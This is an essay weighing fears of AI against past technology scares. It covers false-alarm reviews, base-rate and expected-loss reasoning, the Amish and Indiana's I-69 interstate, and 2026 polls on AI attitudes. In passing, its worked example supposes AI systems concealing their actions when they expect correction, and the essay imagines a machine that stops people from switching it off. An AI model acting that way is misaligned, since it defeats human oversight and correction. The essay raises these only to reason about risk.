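|---|---|
| Radio | 96% |
| Car | 91% |
| Computer | 87% |
| Email | 71% |
| Internet | 69% |
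| Nuclear energy | 48% |
| Nuclear weapons | 19% |
| Cloning of sheep | 15% |

The radio and the car had been around for most of a century by then, so their scores don't show how people felt in 1911. The internet and the cloned sheep were both new, and Americans liked the internet but not the cloning. They didn't fear everything new, though Krugman goes too far when he says that they generally greeted emerging technologies with optimism.

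His figure for 2015 is about technology companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* confirms that 71 per cent of Americans then thought these companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 per cent a negative one. By 2019 the figures were 50 and 33 per cent. People could think worse of the companies and still value technology. In late 2017, when Pew asked what had improved American life most in the past fifty years, 42 per cent named technology, according to the Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light*.

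In *Why Americans fear the AI future* (Noahpinion), the economics blogger Noah Smith is startled by how much more pessimistic Americans seem about AI than about the internet, industrial technology or the nuclear age. The 1999 results support his comparison with the internet but cast doubt on the one with the nuclear age.

People don't fear every new technology, so their fear of AI may be weak evidence about AI. But much of the hostility has nothing to do with loss of control. Krugman blames AI companies' own predictions of mass unemployment, employers and search engines that force AI on people, the data centres, and a distrust of technology companies that began before ChatGPT.

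### Were the earlier fears wrong?

Some past alarms were false, such as the fear that riding in a car would make the brain longer. But cars now kill more than a million people a year, and electric light did keep people up later, which was one of the complaints about it. Most people think the benefits outweigh these harms, and they may be right, but that doesn't mean the critics were mistaken.

McKenna overlooks this distinction. He says that if the inventions on his list had not made life better, "they would not have been adopted." But builders all over the world adopted asbestos, and drivers adopted leaded petrol. The European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain banned asbestos in 1999. In 1924, lead poisoning killed American workers making the petrol additive, and the last country to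 sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The second volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2013, has a chapter on lead in petrol.

Whether the Luddites raised a false alarm depends on whose loss one means. Computational Complexity's *The two fears about technology* (2017), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, separates two claims made by the Luddites' supporters. They were right that the machines were putting people out of work and that this was bad for those people, but wrong that machines would leave mankind far worse off. Later generations earned better wages, but this did not help the croppers who had lost their trade.

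Economists who expect AI to leave overall employment intact are relying on the fact that the second claim failed. In the outline of another article, Krugman warns against using job losses in one trade to predict employment in the whole economy. That is a fair warning to anyone who cites the croppers as proof of coming mass unemployment. But the second claim failed for reasons that may not last. One reader of the Computational Complexity post pointed out that the old methods had fallen so far short of supplying everyone with goods that factories still needed many workers. A few automated plants that could supply the whole world would need far fewer.

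### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Lists of false alarms usually come from people who went looking for them. The European Environment Agency's first volume of cases, from 2001, had the opposite problem, because every case was a real danger that people had acted on too late. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received nothing suitable. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, two researchers on chemical and environmental risk, searched for such examples themselves.

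Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They then compared each case with the findings of international scientific panels, or with national reviews and journal articles where no panel had reported.

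They counted a case as a false positive only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not there. Sorting the list by their verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
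| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A government had acted against a risk that was not there | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the extra maize planted in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that came back in a milder form. Two of these were responses to diseases, not to technologies.

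The share of fears that are false is probably higher than 4 in 88. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and it led parents to refuse the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. They also demand strong evidence before they call a risk absent, so they class doubtful cases as unsettled. They class genetically modified organisms this way, and they list the flavouring MSG as a real risk. Many food scientists would dispute both decisions, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

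The 28 real risks are harder to dismiss. Critics of regulation had offered the cases on the list as false alarms, so it should be biased towards fears that proved unfounded. Even if every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, nearly a third of the list would still be real dangers. But the review covers only health and the environment, so it gives no rate for fears about jobs, morals or machines that escape control.

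A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster is easy to mistake for a false alarm, because the disaster doesn't happen. One such supposed false alarm came in 1974, when scientists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which cite a United Nations estimate, this prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

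### Is AI the same kind of case?

The argument from history depends on the reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares the new one. In a discussion among readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, one asked people who argue by analogy to at least use close analogies. There are close analogies for job losses. Railway employees demanded limits on buses in 1926 because they feared for their jobs, and a union that wants limits on AI today is doing much the same thing.

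The past false alarms most like the fear of losing control of AI may be earlier scares about AI itself. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some articles suggested that this could be the end of mankind. The Computational Complexity post calls that "just stupid", and says the idea of machines that turn on people seems like bad science fiction. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a system that can write software and send messages. A harmless machine today also doesn't disprove a prediction that some future machine will be dangerous.

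A better reason to group AI with ordinary technologies is that companies want products that do what customers ask, and they lose money if they don't fix the ones that misbehave. Engineers made electrical wiring much safer in this way. But the motive doesn't always work. According to PreventionWeb, companies in some of the 2013 report's cases hid or ignored evidence of risk, and the report warns that new technologies now spread faster than societies can learn what is wrong with them.

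The main objection to dismissing fears about AI because of past false alarms is that the argument for loss of control depends on abilities that earlier inventions lacked. A car can kill people, but it can't work out that someone plans to switch it off and try to stop them. If AI systems never gain that ability, or never use it against their overseers, the comparison with cars holds. But people disagree about whether they will, so anyone who makes the comparison in advance is assuming what they need to show.

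The historical record also can't include our own extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If a hundred species on different planets each developed a technology with a one-in-ten chance of wiping them out, about ninety would survive. Their historians could truthfully write that no technology had ever wiped out their species, just as they could if the chance had been one in a million.

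This survivorship problem doesn't make extinction more likely, and it doesn't hide smaller disasters. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect the historical record to include several that killed a tenth of humanity, and it doesn't. So history offers some reassurance about technology in general, but very little about a machine with abilities that no earlier machine had.

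### A worked example

Suppose that historians list 100 technologies that people feared, and that 5 of them proved gravely harmful. If AI is a typical member of the list, it has a 5 per cent chance of proving gravely harmful. This base rate supports the conclusion that the alarm about AI is false.

Whether to act on the fear depends on what is at stake. If a harm has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost $100 million, the expected loss is 5 percent of $100 million, or $5 million. Preventing it for $10 million would cost twice that, so if the country could repair the harm, the sensible course is to wait and pay for the damage if it comes.

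If the same 5 per cent chance applied to the death of all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 400 million lives, and nobody could wait and repair the damage afterwards. Ignoring the fear would be reckless even though it would still probably be wrong.

However, this second calculation treats the chance of grave harm as the chance of extinction. The five harmful technologies in the example did the kind of harm that asbestos did, and none of them killed everyone. If only one in fifty gravely harmful technologies could do that, the chance for AI falls to 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to eight million lives. That is still an enormous loss, but "one in fifty" is a guess, and there is no record of human extinction from which to get a better number.

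Evidence about AI should then raise or lower the estimate. The earlier 5 per cent chance of grave harm is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Suppose testers find that AI systems conceal what they are doing when they expect correction, and that this finding is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. If researchers instead learn to read a system's aims reliably from its inner workings, and that success is four times as likely if AI is safe, dividing the original odds by four gives 1 to 76, or about 1.3 per cent.

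People feared all 100 technologies on the list, so the public's fear is no reason to change the estimate again. A warning from the inventors might be a reason if inventors seldom warned about the other 99, although AI researchers' own estimates of the risk vary widely. Most of the serious disagreement about loss of control is about numbers like the "four" in this example, and the history of electric light is irrelevant to those numbers.

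### Can a tiny chance of a vast loss justify anything?

Many people are rightly suspicious of multiplying a probability by eight billion lives. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him. But however small a chance you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh it. Anyone who always acted on the multiplication would have to hand over the wallet, and to obey every other crank who described a big enough catastrophe.

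Someone could also use the same multiplication to argue against pausing AI research, by claiming that a pause has a tiny chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague. Tiny chances of vast losses are therefore not enough to decide whether to pause or to hurry.

This is a good objection to acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it doesn't apply to a 5 per cent chance, and hardly applies to 0.1 per cent. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one in any given year is below one in a hundred, and nobody thinks they have been tricked. A critic who uses the objection against fear of AI therefore has to show that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, which takes evidence about AI rather than a list of old panics.

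Even a sizeable chance of disaster doesn't justify every precaution, as the swine flu vaccination of 1976 shows. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January, and one died. Hansen and Tickner report that the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the nerve disease, six of them fatal.

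Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. But one of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members discussed this during a break, and rejected it because people might die while the vaccine was on its way to them.

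## The comparison with the Amish and highway planners

People in charge can also set a worry aside without claiming that it is false. People who fear a future directed by machines can be compared to the Amish, a Christian group whose members travel by horse and buggy. Highway planners may respect the Amish and have no objection to their beliefs, but the Amish are few, and their opinion of cars doesn't affect where the planners put the road. On this view, the people who build and govern AI similarly see those who worry about it as sincere, few and irrelevant to the plan.

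In 2015 critics of the technology industry were close to this position. Washington's politicians had largely left the industry alone, according to the *Washington Post* article that NDTV republished, and a Senate bill to regulate self-driving cars had made no progress. Andrew Keen, who had written a book attacking the internet, said nobody had ever heard of him or his fellow critic Astra Taylor. The Future of Life Institute had started only the year before, when 33 people met at Max Tegmark's home.

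### How the Amish decide about technology

The Amish do not reject everything new. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) describes a family in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, whose three buggies all have electric lights with rechargeable batteries. One buggy also has battery-powered windscreen wipers.

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, visited the Amish several times and wrote about them in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. Near Lancaster he found a furniture workshop with one electric light bulb and deafening power saws, sanders and drills. A diesel engine behind the building compressed air into a large tank, and pipes carried the air to every machine. The Amish call this "Amish electricity", and some workshops refit blenders and sewing machines to run on it.

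Kelly explains that when the Amish wired their homes to a generator in town, they became more tied to the town's rhythms and concerns, while their religion requires them to stay separate from the outside world. A compressor in the yard gives them power without that tie. It also can't run a television, as one minister remarks in a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore of Arizona State University, which the website Peaceful Societies summarises.

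The Amish apply similar reasoning to cars. When cars first appeared, they noticed that drivers went off to other towns instead of visiting friends and sick people nearby. The Old Order Amish, the most conservative branch, therefore refuse to own cars, but they will ride in someone else's. Kelly saw outsiders driving vans full of Amish men to work in small factories.

The rules differ between communities, but Kelly describes a common way of setting them. A member who wants to try a new device asks the bishop, who may agree on condition that the member gives it up if the church decides it is doing harm. The neighbours then watch how it affects the family and everyone else. Credit cards failed their trial because some farmers ran up debts that their relatives had to help repay. Mobile phones did better. The first people to ask for them were reportedly two ministers who also worked as contractors,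 and the bishops suggested keeping the phones in their drivers' vans. Bishops can still withdraw permission years later.

The Amish accept some surprisingly modern technology. Kelly met Amish farmers who planted genetically modified corn. Insects weaken the stalks of ordinary corn, and farmers then have to pitch the broken ones into the thresher by hand. The modified corn let these farmers go on using their old equipment, stay out of debt and keep the family farm intact.

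Kelly's enthusiasm for these inventions can make the Amish sound like engineers, though he does say that religion comes first and that they often have no logical reason for a rule. Wetmore adds that they keep some old technology because it sets them apart from their neighbours, and that some districts forbid buttons, which they consider a sign of pride. But when the Amish consider a new device, they mostly ask how it will affect their life together, and care much less about how new it is.

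The Amish have not decided what to do about AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* relays a report about Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones. He needed to research an excavating machine for his employer, so he called ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone. Marcus Yoder, of the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish there have web access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

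### An interstate through an Amish settlement

Highway planners in southwestern Indiana did have to deal with Amish objections. The Amish first settled there in 1868 or 1869, according to the State of Indiana's *Amish Settlement*. In 1998 the state outlined possible routes for an extension of Interstate 69 from Indianapolis to Evansville, and one of them crossed the Amish farms in Daviess County.

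The Associated Press' *Amish community tries to stand in way of interstate construction* reports that 692 people, about half the community, signed a petition against that route, an unusual step for the Amish. "We do not understand why it is necessary to do such great harm," they wrote, adding that they did not wish such harm on their non-Amish neighbours either. Their worries were mostly practical. Few had telephones, so they depended on visiting each other. They held church meetings in members' homes and moved the benches every week by horse-drawn buggy.

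Governor Frank O'Bannon chose the route in 2003, according to Roads & Bridges' *Seamless Connectivity*, and it went through the settlement. The Federal Highway Administration approved it on 24 March 2004, according to its *I-69 Evansville to Indianapolis Tier 2 Studies*. The road threatened to cut off at least a dozen farms from the rest of the settlement. One of them belonged to Eugene Stoll, a bricklayer and farmer whose great-grandfather had bought the land in the 1860s. "I want to be left alone," he told the Associated Press.

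The planners had serious reasons for their choice. J. Bryan Nicol, who ran the state's transport department, said the route would do less environmental damage than the others they had studied. It also passed near a naval base at Crane and Indiana University at Bloomington. Officials expected it to take 27 minutes off the drive between Indianapolis and Evansville and to create 4,600 jobs by 2025. The head of the county's growth council thought the road could help the Amish too, since their businesses made up most of the county's tourist trade.

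Nicol said the state had to be sensitive to the community's concerns. He promised overpasses and underpasses so that the Amish could cross the interstate, and an office where they could make suggestions about access. The Indiana Department of Transportation lists papers from an access committee among its documents for that stretch of road. So the state did more than make a promise to a reporter, although the committee may not have changed anything.

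In April 2007 the Federal Highway Administration's *Notice of Final Federal Agency Actions on Proposed Highway in Indiana* (2007) announced a limit on lawsuits over the approved project. The state had already committed $2.6 billion in 2005 from the lease of a toll road in the north to a highway programme that included the extension, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The State of Indiana (2010) reported that a contract for six miles of new road in Daviess County came in 30 per cent below the estimate.

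The first 67 miles of the I-69 corridor, from Evansville to Crane, opened on 19 November 2012 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Highly Anticipated I-69 Corridor in Indiana Opens Ahead of Schedule*, 2012). In August 2024, Governor Eric Holcomb and former governors Mitch Daniels and Mike Pence celebrated the opening of the whole corridor to Indianapolis (WJTS, 2024).

The interstate now crosses the Amish area between mile markers 68 and 72. In a short history of the settlement written for people driving through, the State of Indiana tells them to expect windmills, horses and laundry drying in the wind. The state says the Old Order Amish still farm there and run restaurants and other businesses. That is some evidence that the community survived the road, but poor evidence of how the families on the cut-off farms have fared.

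Business people are happier with I-69. Inside INdiana Business' *A look at I-69's impact on southwest Indiana as final section opens* credits the interstate with helping companies and economic growth in the region since 2012.

### Does it matter how many people object?

The comparison fails on size alone, because the Amish were a few hundred petitioners in a state of millions, while most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

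But a larger group also tried to stop Interstate 69. Thomas Tokarski and his family, who were not Amish, objected to the cost. Dellinger's *When This Was All Field* quotes a letter to Senator Richard Lugar in which they predicted opposition from environmentalists, from people whose homes and farms lay in the way, and from citizens who cared how the government spent its money. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *State responds to I-69 environmental concerns* (2015), Tokarski said his organisation had collected close to 150,000 signatures against the stretch in Monroe County. That was more than 200 times as many as the Amish had, but construction still went ahead.

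The figure is Tokarski's own, and signing a petition takes little effort. He also said that his side had almost stopped the project before Mitch Daniels became governor in 2005. Daniels raised the money for it by leasing out the toll road. If Tokarski is right, the change of governor affected the outcome more than the number of people on either side did.

### Who can stay out of it, and who gets hurt

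The Amish can refuse to own cars, but they still have to share the road with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Traditional travel puts Amish at risk* (2007) describes Amish families in Christian County, Kentucky, taking their buggies onto Highway 41 to get to church, past flashing signs that warn drivers about the buggies.

Someone who dislikes AI can likewise decline to use a chatbot, but this protects them from very little. A translator who never uses AI can still lose customers to people who do. A fraudster can clone the voice of a man who has never heard of the software. And if developers lost control of a superintelligence, people who had never used it would be in as much danger as everyone else.

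The three worries differ in who bears the harm. A highway mostly harms the people beside it and mostly benefits people elsewhere. Larry Michel, a farmer on the route, told IBJ that he could see a use for the interstate but that it would force him to travel at least five miles to a field one mile from his house. The extra four miles would be a nuisance in a truck, but they would take 20 to 24 minutes in a buggy, which Wetmore says travels at 10 to 12 miles an hour. The interstate was supposed to save drivers only slightly more time than that on the whole trip from Evansville to Indianapolis.

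Job losses from AI could follow this pattern, with a few trades bearing the harm while everyone else gets cheaper services. A government could then offer displaced workers the equivalent of the bridge Indiana promised the Amish, such as payments or training for other jobs. Such help may be too small or come too late, but there would still be people to receive it and others to pay for it.

Loss of control over AI doesn't fit the pattern. A highway planner can live far from the traffic, but if loss of control led to human extinction, everyone who builds AI would die too, including the heads of AI companies and their families. No payment could make up for it afterwards.

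### Is the objection a matter of faith?

Officials can respect a religious objection without deciding whether it is correct. If a church teaches its members to stay apart from the world, no engineer can test the teaching, but the state can try to leave room for people who believe it. Officials do need to decide whether a claim that a bridge will collapse is correct, because if it is, nobody should drive over the bridge, whatever they believe.

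The fear of losing control of AI is a claim about what certain machines would do, and it may be false. But officials who respond to it as they would to a religious custom can feel tolerant while ignoring it, and they never have to find out whether it is true.

Some objections to AI are about how people ought to live. A parent may think children should learn to write without help even if the software writes perfectly, and no safety test will change her mind. The comparison fits such a parent better than it fits Stuart Russell.

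The comparison doesn't fit even the Amish petitioners well. Their religion explains why they travelled by buggy, but they also made a factual claim that the road would divide their farms and make it hard to visit each other. Nicol did not deny this. He and his colleagues had decided that the benefits outweighed the harm, which is reasonable when planners know roughly how large the harm will be and can reduce it with bridges. Nobody knows how large the harm from AI will be, and much of the dispute is about that.

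### When the planners share the worry

The heads of leading AI companies have publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, while nobody at the Indiana transport department seems to have feared a comparable danger from the interstate. The finance columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Roughly Daily, says Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are probably the three most famous people who worry about AI. All three run companies that build it. Levine sees a surprisingly strong correlation between worrying loudly about AI and being good at building it.

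A correlation based on three celebrities is weak evidence, and it exists partly because reporters pay more attention to worried chief executives than to worried people in ordinary jobs. But the comparison only works if the planners see the objection as someone else's concern, and these men have said publicly that they share it.

The comparison does fit investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, who think the fear is mistaken. An outsider might reasonably ask what difference the others' worry makes if they keep building AI. They could answer that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one, which may be true but is still an argument for building AI.

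### Consultation about the crossings

The comparison is most accurate about power. Indiana officials said they were sympathetic to the Amish and offered to hear suggestions about access to the road. The state did not mock the Amish or try to drive them out. By the time the access office was due to open, however, the federal government had already approved the route, so the Amish could influence the bridges but had little chance of moving the road.

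Public consultation about AI can work in the same way. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd describes an OpenAI-funded experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group. A chatbot asked 500 people how ChatGPT should answer difficult moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then asked them about their past decisions until they arrived at the values behind their answers. Participants voted on which of two values was wiser in a particular situation, and the researchers combined the votes into a chart of values. Of the participants, 89 per cent agreed that the chart represented their preferred value fairly, even if it hadn't won.

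That is a thoughtful way to ask people how a chatbot should behave, which is all the researchers were trying to do. But it gave participants no say over whether OpenAI should build a more powerful one. Boyd quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that power belongs to whoever decides which options people have.

In the planners' defence, no state could build roads if every group of 692 people had a veto. Moving Interstate 69 would have put it on someone else's land, which the Amish had said they did not want. Planners also don't always favour the majority. Amish America's *This State Could Seize Homeowners' Land to Build An Amish Buggy Lane* reports on a plan for a buggy lane beside U.S. 6, another Indiana highway. The Amish stood to benefit, but three residents of the town of Bremen felt ignored, complaining that the same transport department had promised open houses and never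 held them.

This defence works when a small group's interests lose out to those of a much larger one, but it is much less convincing when the people without a say are the majority.

### The Amish as an example to follow

Other writers say the Amish make better decisions about technology than the rest of us. *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (Front Porch Republic, 2026) describes a family trip to Shipshewana, Indiana, during which the writer wondered what the Amish would do.

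Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, had used the same example in *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024). He gave an article from his laboratory on the size of YouTube to Google's NotebookLM, a program that answers questions about documents its user supplies. It produced a good summary with careful footnotes. When he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that his documents didn't cover biology. He concluded that the program could write a literature review worthy of a fairly high grade. This frightened him, because students who relied on it might never learn to read a pile of papers and connect them. He wanted academics to discuss what the tool was for before they adopted it, as the Amish would.

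Boyd calls this kind of deliberate choice "Amistics", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015). In the novel, people five thousand years after a disaster use it for the choices different cultures made about which technologies to live with. Stephenson's point is that every culture makes such choices, usually without noticing. Boyd wants families, congregations and schools to make them consciously, by deciding what sort of life they want before they decide which tools would help.

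This is good advice for some decisions that a group can make without an AI company's permission. A child finds it easier to go without a smartphone if her friends don't have one, so a family can keep to a rule more easily when other parents agree to it too. A university department could agree that first-year students must write their own literature reviews.

Amish discipline also depends on consent. More than 90 per cent of young Amish people accept baptism and its obligations, according to Tenner's *Plain Technology* (2005). Most towns and universities have nothing comparable. Boyd admits that even the head of a school district may answer to too many people with different values to make such a choice. Kelly, in *The Technium*, doubts that the method would work for everyone else, because modern societies, though good at trying things, are bad at giving them up together.

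Amistics offers much less help with loss of control. The Amish learn by trial, letting an enthusiast use a new device until they see harm. Kelly contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which nobody uses a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. The elders can ban credit cards after a few farmers get into debt, but a ban would come too late if the harm were that people could no longer correct or stop the machine.

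Refusing such a system also doesn't protect a community if a company elsewhere builds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky demands that AI be shut down, but Boyd objects that ordinary readers have no power to do this, and that thinking in those terms distracts communities from what they can decide. Boyd is right that readers lack this power, but Yudkowsky could still be right about the danger.

Boyd himself recommends something similar for autonomous weapons. He wants a complete ban, but concedes that neither he nor his readers can halt the arms industry, and suggests that they press their representatives for partial limits, such as an international rule that AI may target tanks and planes but not people. A congregation can't make that rule itself, just as the families in Daviess County couldn't choose the route of the interstate.

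## What surveys show about the gap between the public and AI insiders

On 8 October 2026 the Associated Press published a poll with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". That is about 170 million people. Another 27 per cent called the pace "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

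Other pollsters get nearly the same answer. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly". In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, run from 29 May to 1 June, 65 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. Three weeks earlier, 71 per cent had said so in response to a similar question.

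Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone picked one of the three speeds. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same as in Pew's poll, but the share saying the pace was about right was eight points higher. So people without a firm view may tend to say the pace is about right when they have to choose. But the polls were eight months apart, and opinion could have changed in between.

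CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, offered four choices about what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent of respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Eighty-six per cent also supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

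That question mentioned only one downside, and people might answer differently if the pollster also mentioned China. But the AP-NORC poll gives some idea of how they weigh that concern. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### How the wording changes the answer

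Max Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, distrusted single polls, so he compared five. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked randomly recruited people the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that all five remaining surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The size of the positive group depended heavily on the answers offered. Pew asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer, equally both. Gallup and Bentley University also offered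 a middle answer when they surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and they too found 9 per cent positive. But when Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, with no middle answer, 34 per cent said more good and 55 per cent said more harm.

A third of Americans expect AI to do them more good than harm, but fewer than one in ten are enthusiastic, so AI companies and their critics can both cite accurate figures to support their case. Opinion is more lopsided among people with strong views. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

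YouGov surveys people who sign up and pays them for their answers, so Roser's rule would exclude it. But its result on the pace of AI is within two points of Pew's, which suggests the method didn't distort that result much.

The wording of a survey question affects answers most when the subject is extinction. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked whether people agreed with a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed.

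These answers are compatible. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can be very concerned about it and still reject the claim that everyone will die. Roser reads the 73 per cent as people who believe there is a risk, which is reasonable, although some may never have thought about it before the interview. YouGov concludes from its question that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. That goes too far, because people who don't believe extinction is certain may still believe the risk is serious.

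### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

The most common of the three worries is about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that in its June survey 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier, and 5 per cent expected more. This is a forecast about the whole country, so the 71 per cent includes people who feel safe in their own jobs, and perhaps some who look forward to less work.

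Harms from existing uses of AI are close behind. Pew found that 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears asked about AI specifically for the first time in April 2026, when it questioned 1,221 adults. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, lists corrupt officials as the top fear, with 61.1 per cent afraid or very afraid of them. AI's harm to politics came third at 51.9 per cent, just ahead of a loved one's serious illness at 51.8 per cent. AI's harm to the economy came seventh.

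The number of people who fear a loss of control is harder to measure. The AP-NORC question about keeping AI under human control measures what people want from the government, and they can want it to act without expecting a loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So loss of control is the bigger worry for about a third of Americans, although many of the others may fear it too.

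Public fear of AI is often attributed to films. Pew tested something close to this by asking people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. These answers don't rule out an influence from films, since people may fear something other than the first thing they think of. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator* himself.

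People are also gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16 per cent a positive one, while 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves and 23 per cent a positive one. YouGov found people almost evenly split about AI's effect on their own lives and says it has seen the same pattern on many other subjects. This difference is the best reason in the polls for discounting some of the worry, because people know their own lives better than they know the country, and what they hear about the country may be too bleak. Asked about their own use of chatbots, 30 per cent of Americans say the tools help their productivity and only 5 per cent say they hurt it.

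But this argument works much better for present harms than for future ones, because using a chatbot today gives people little evidence about their jobs in three years or about a far more capable system.

### Does the worry come from ignorance?

Americans grew more worried about AI even as they learned more about it, whereas their worry should have faded if ignorance had caused it. In 2022, 26 per cent told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. By early 2026 about half had, and about half used chatbots. Over the same period the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and the share has barely changed since.

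Comparing people at a single point in time gives the theory more support. Among Germans who have heard a lot about AI, 26 per cent are more concerned than excited, compared with 41 per cent of those who have heard little or nothing. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) describes a similar pattern in many countries. In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of weekly AI users feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. Familiarity may reduce fear, or people who fear AI may avoid it, but either way nearly half of the weekly users had this fear.

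On jobs, though, the pattern reverses. In about half the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to predict job losses, partly because people who know little about AI often say they aren't sure.

Young Americans' worry about AI is hard to explain as ignorance or nostalgia. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet 48 per cent of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 or over. Among Americans under 35, the share more concerned than excited rose from 40 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. YouGov's results are more positive, with 45 per cent of adults under 45 expecting AI to be good for them personally and 32 per cent expecting it to be bad. The surveys use different age groups, and people can benefit from a technology that they think is bad for the country.

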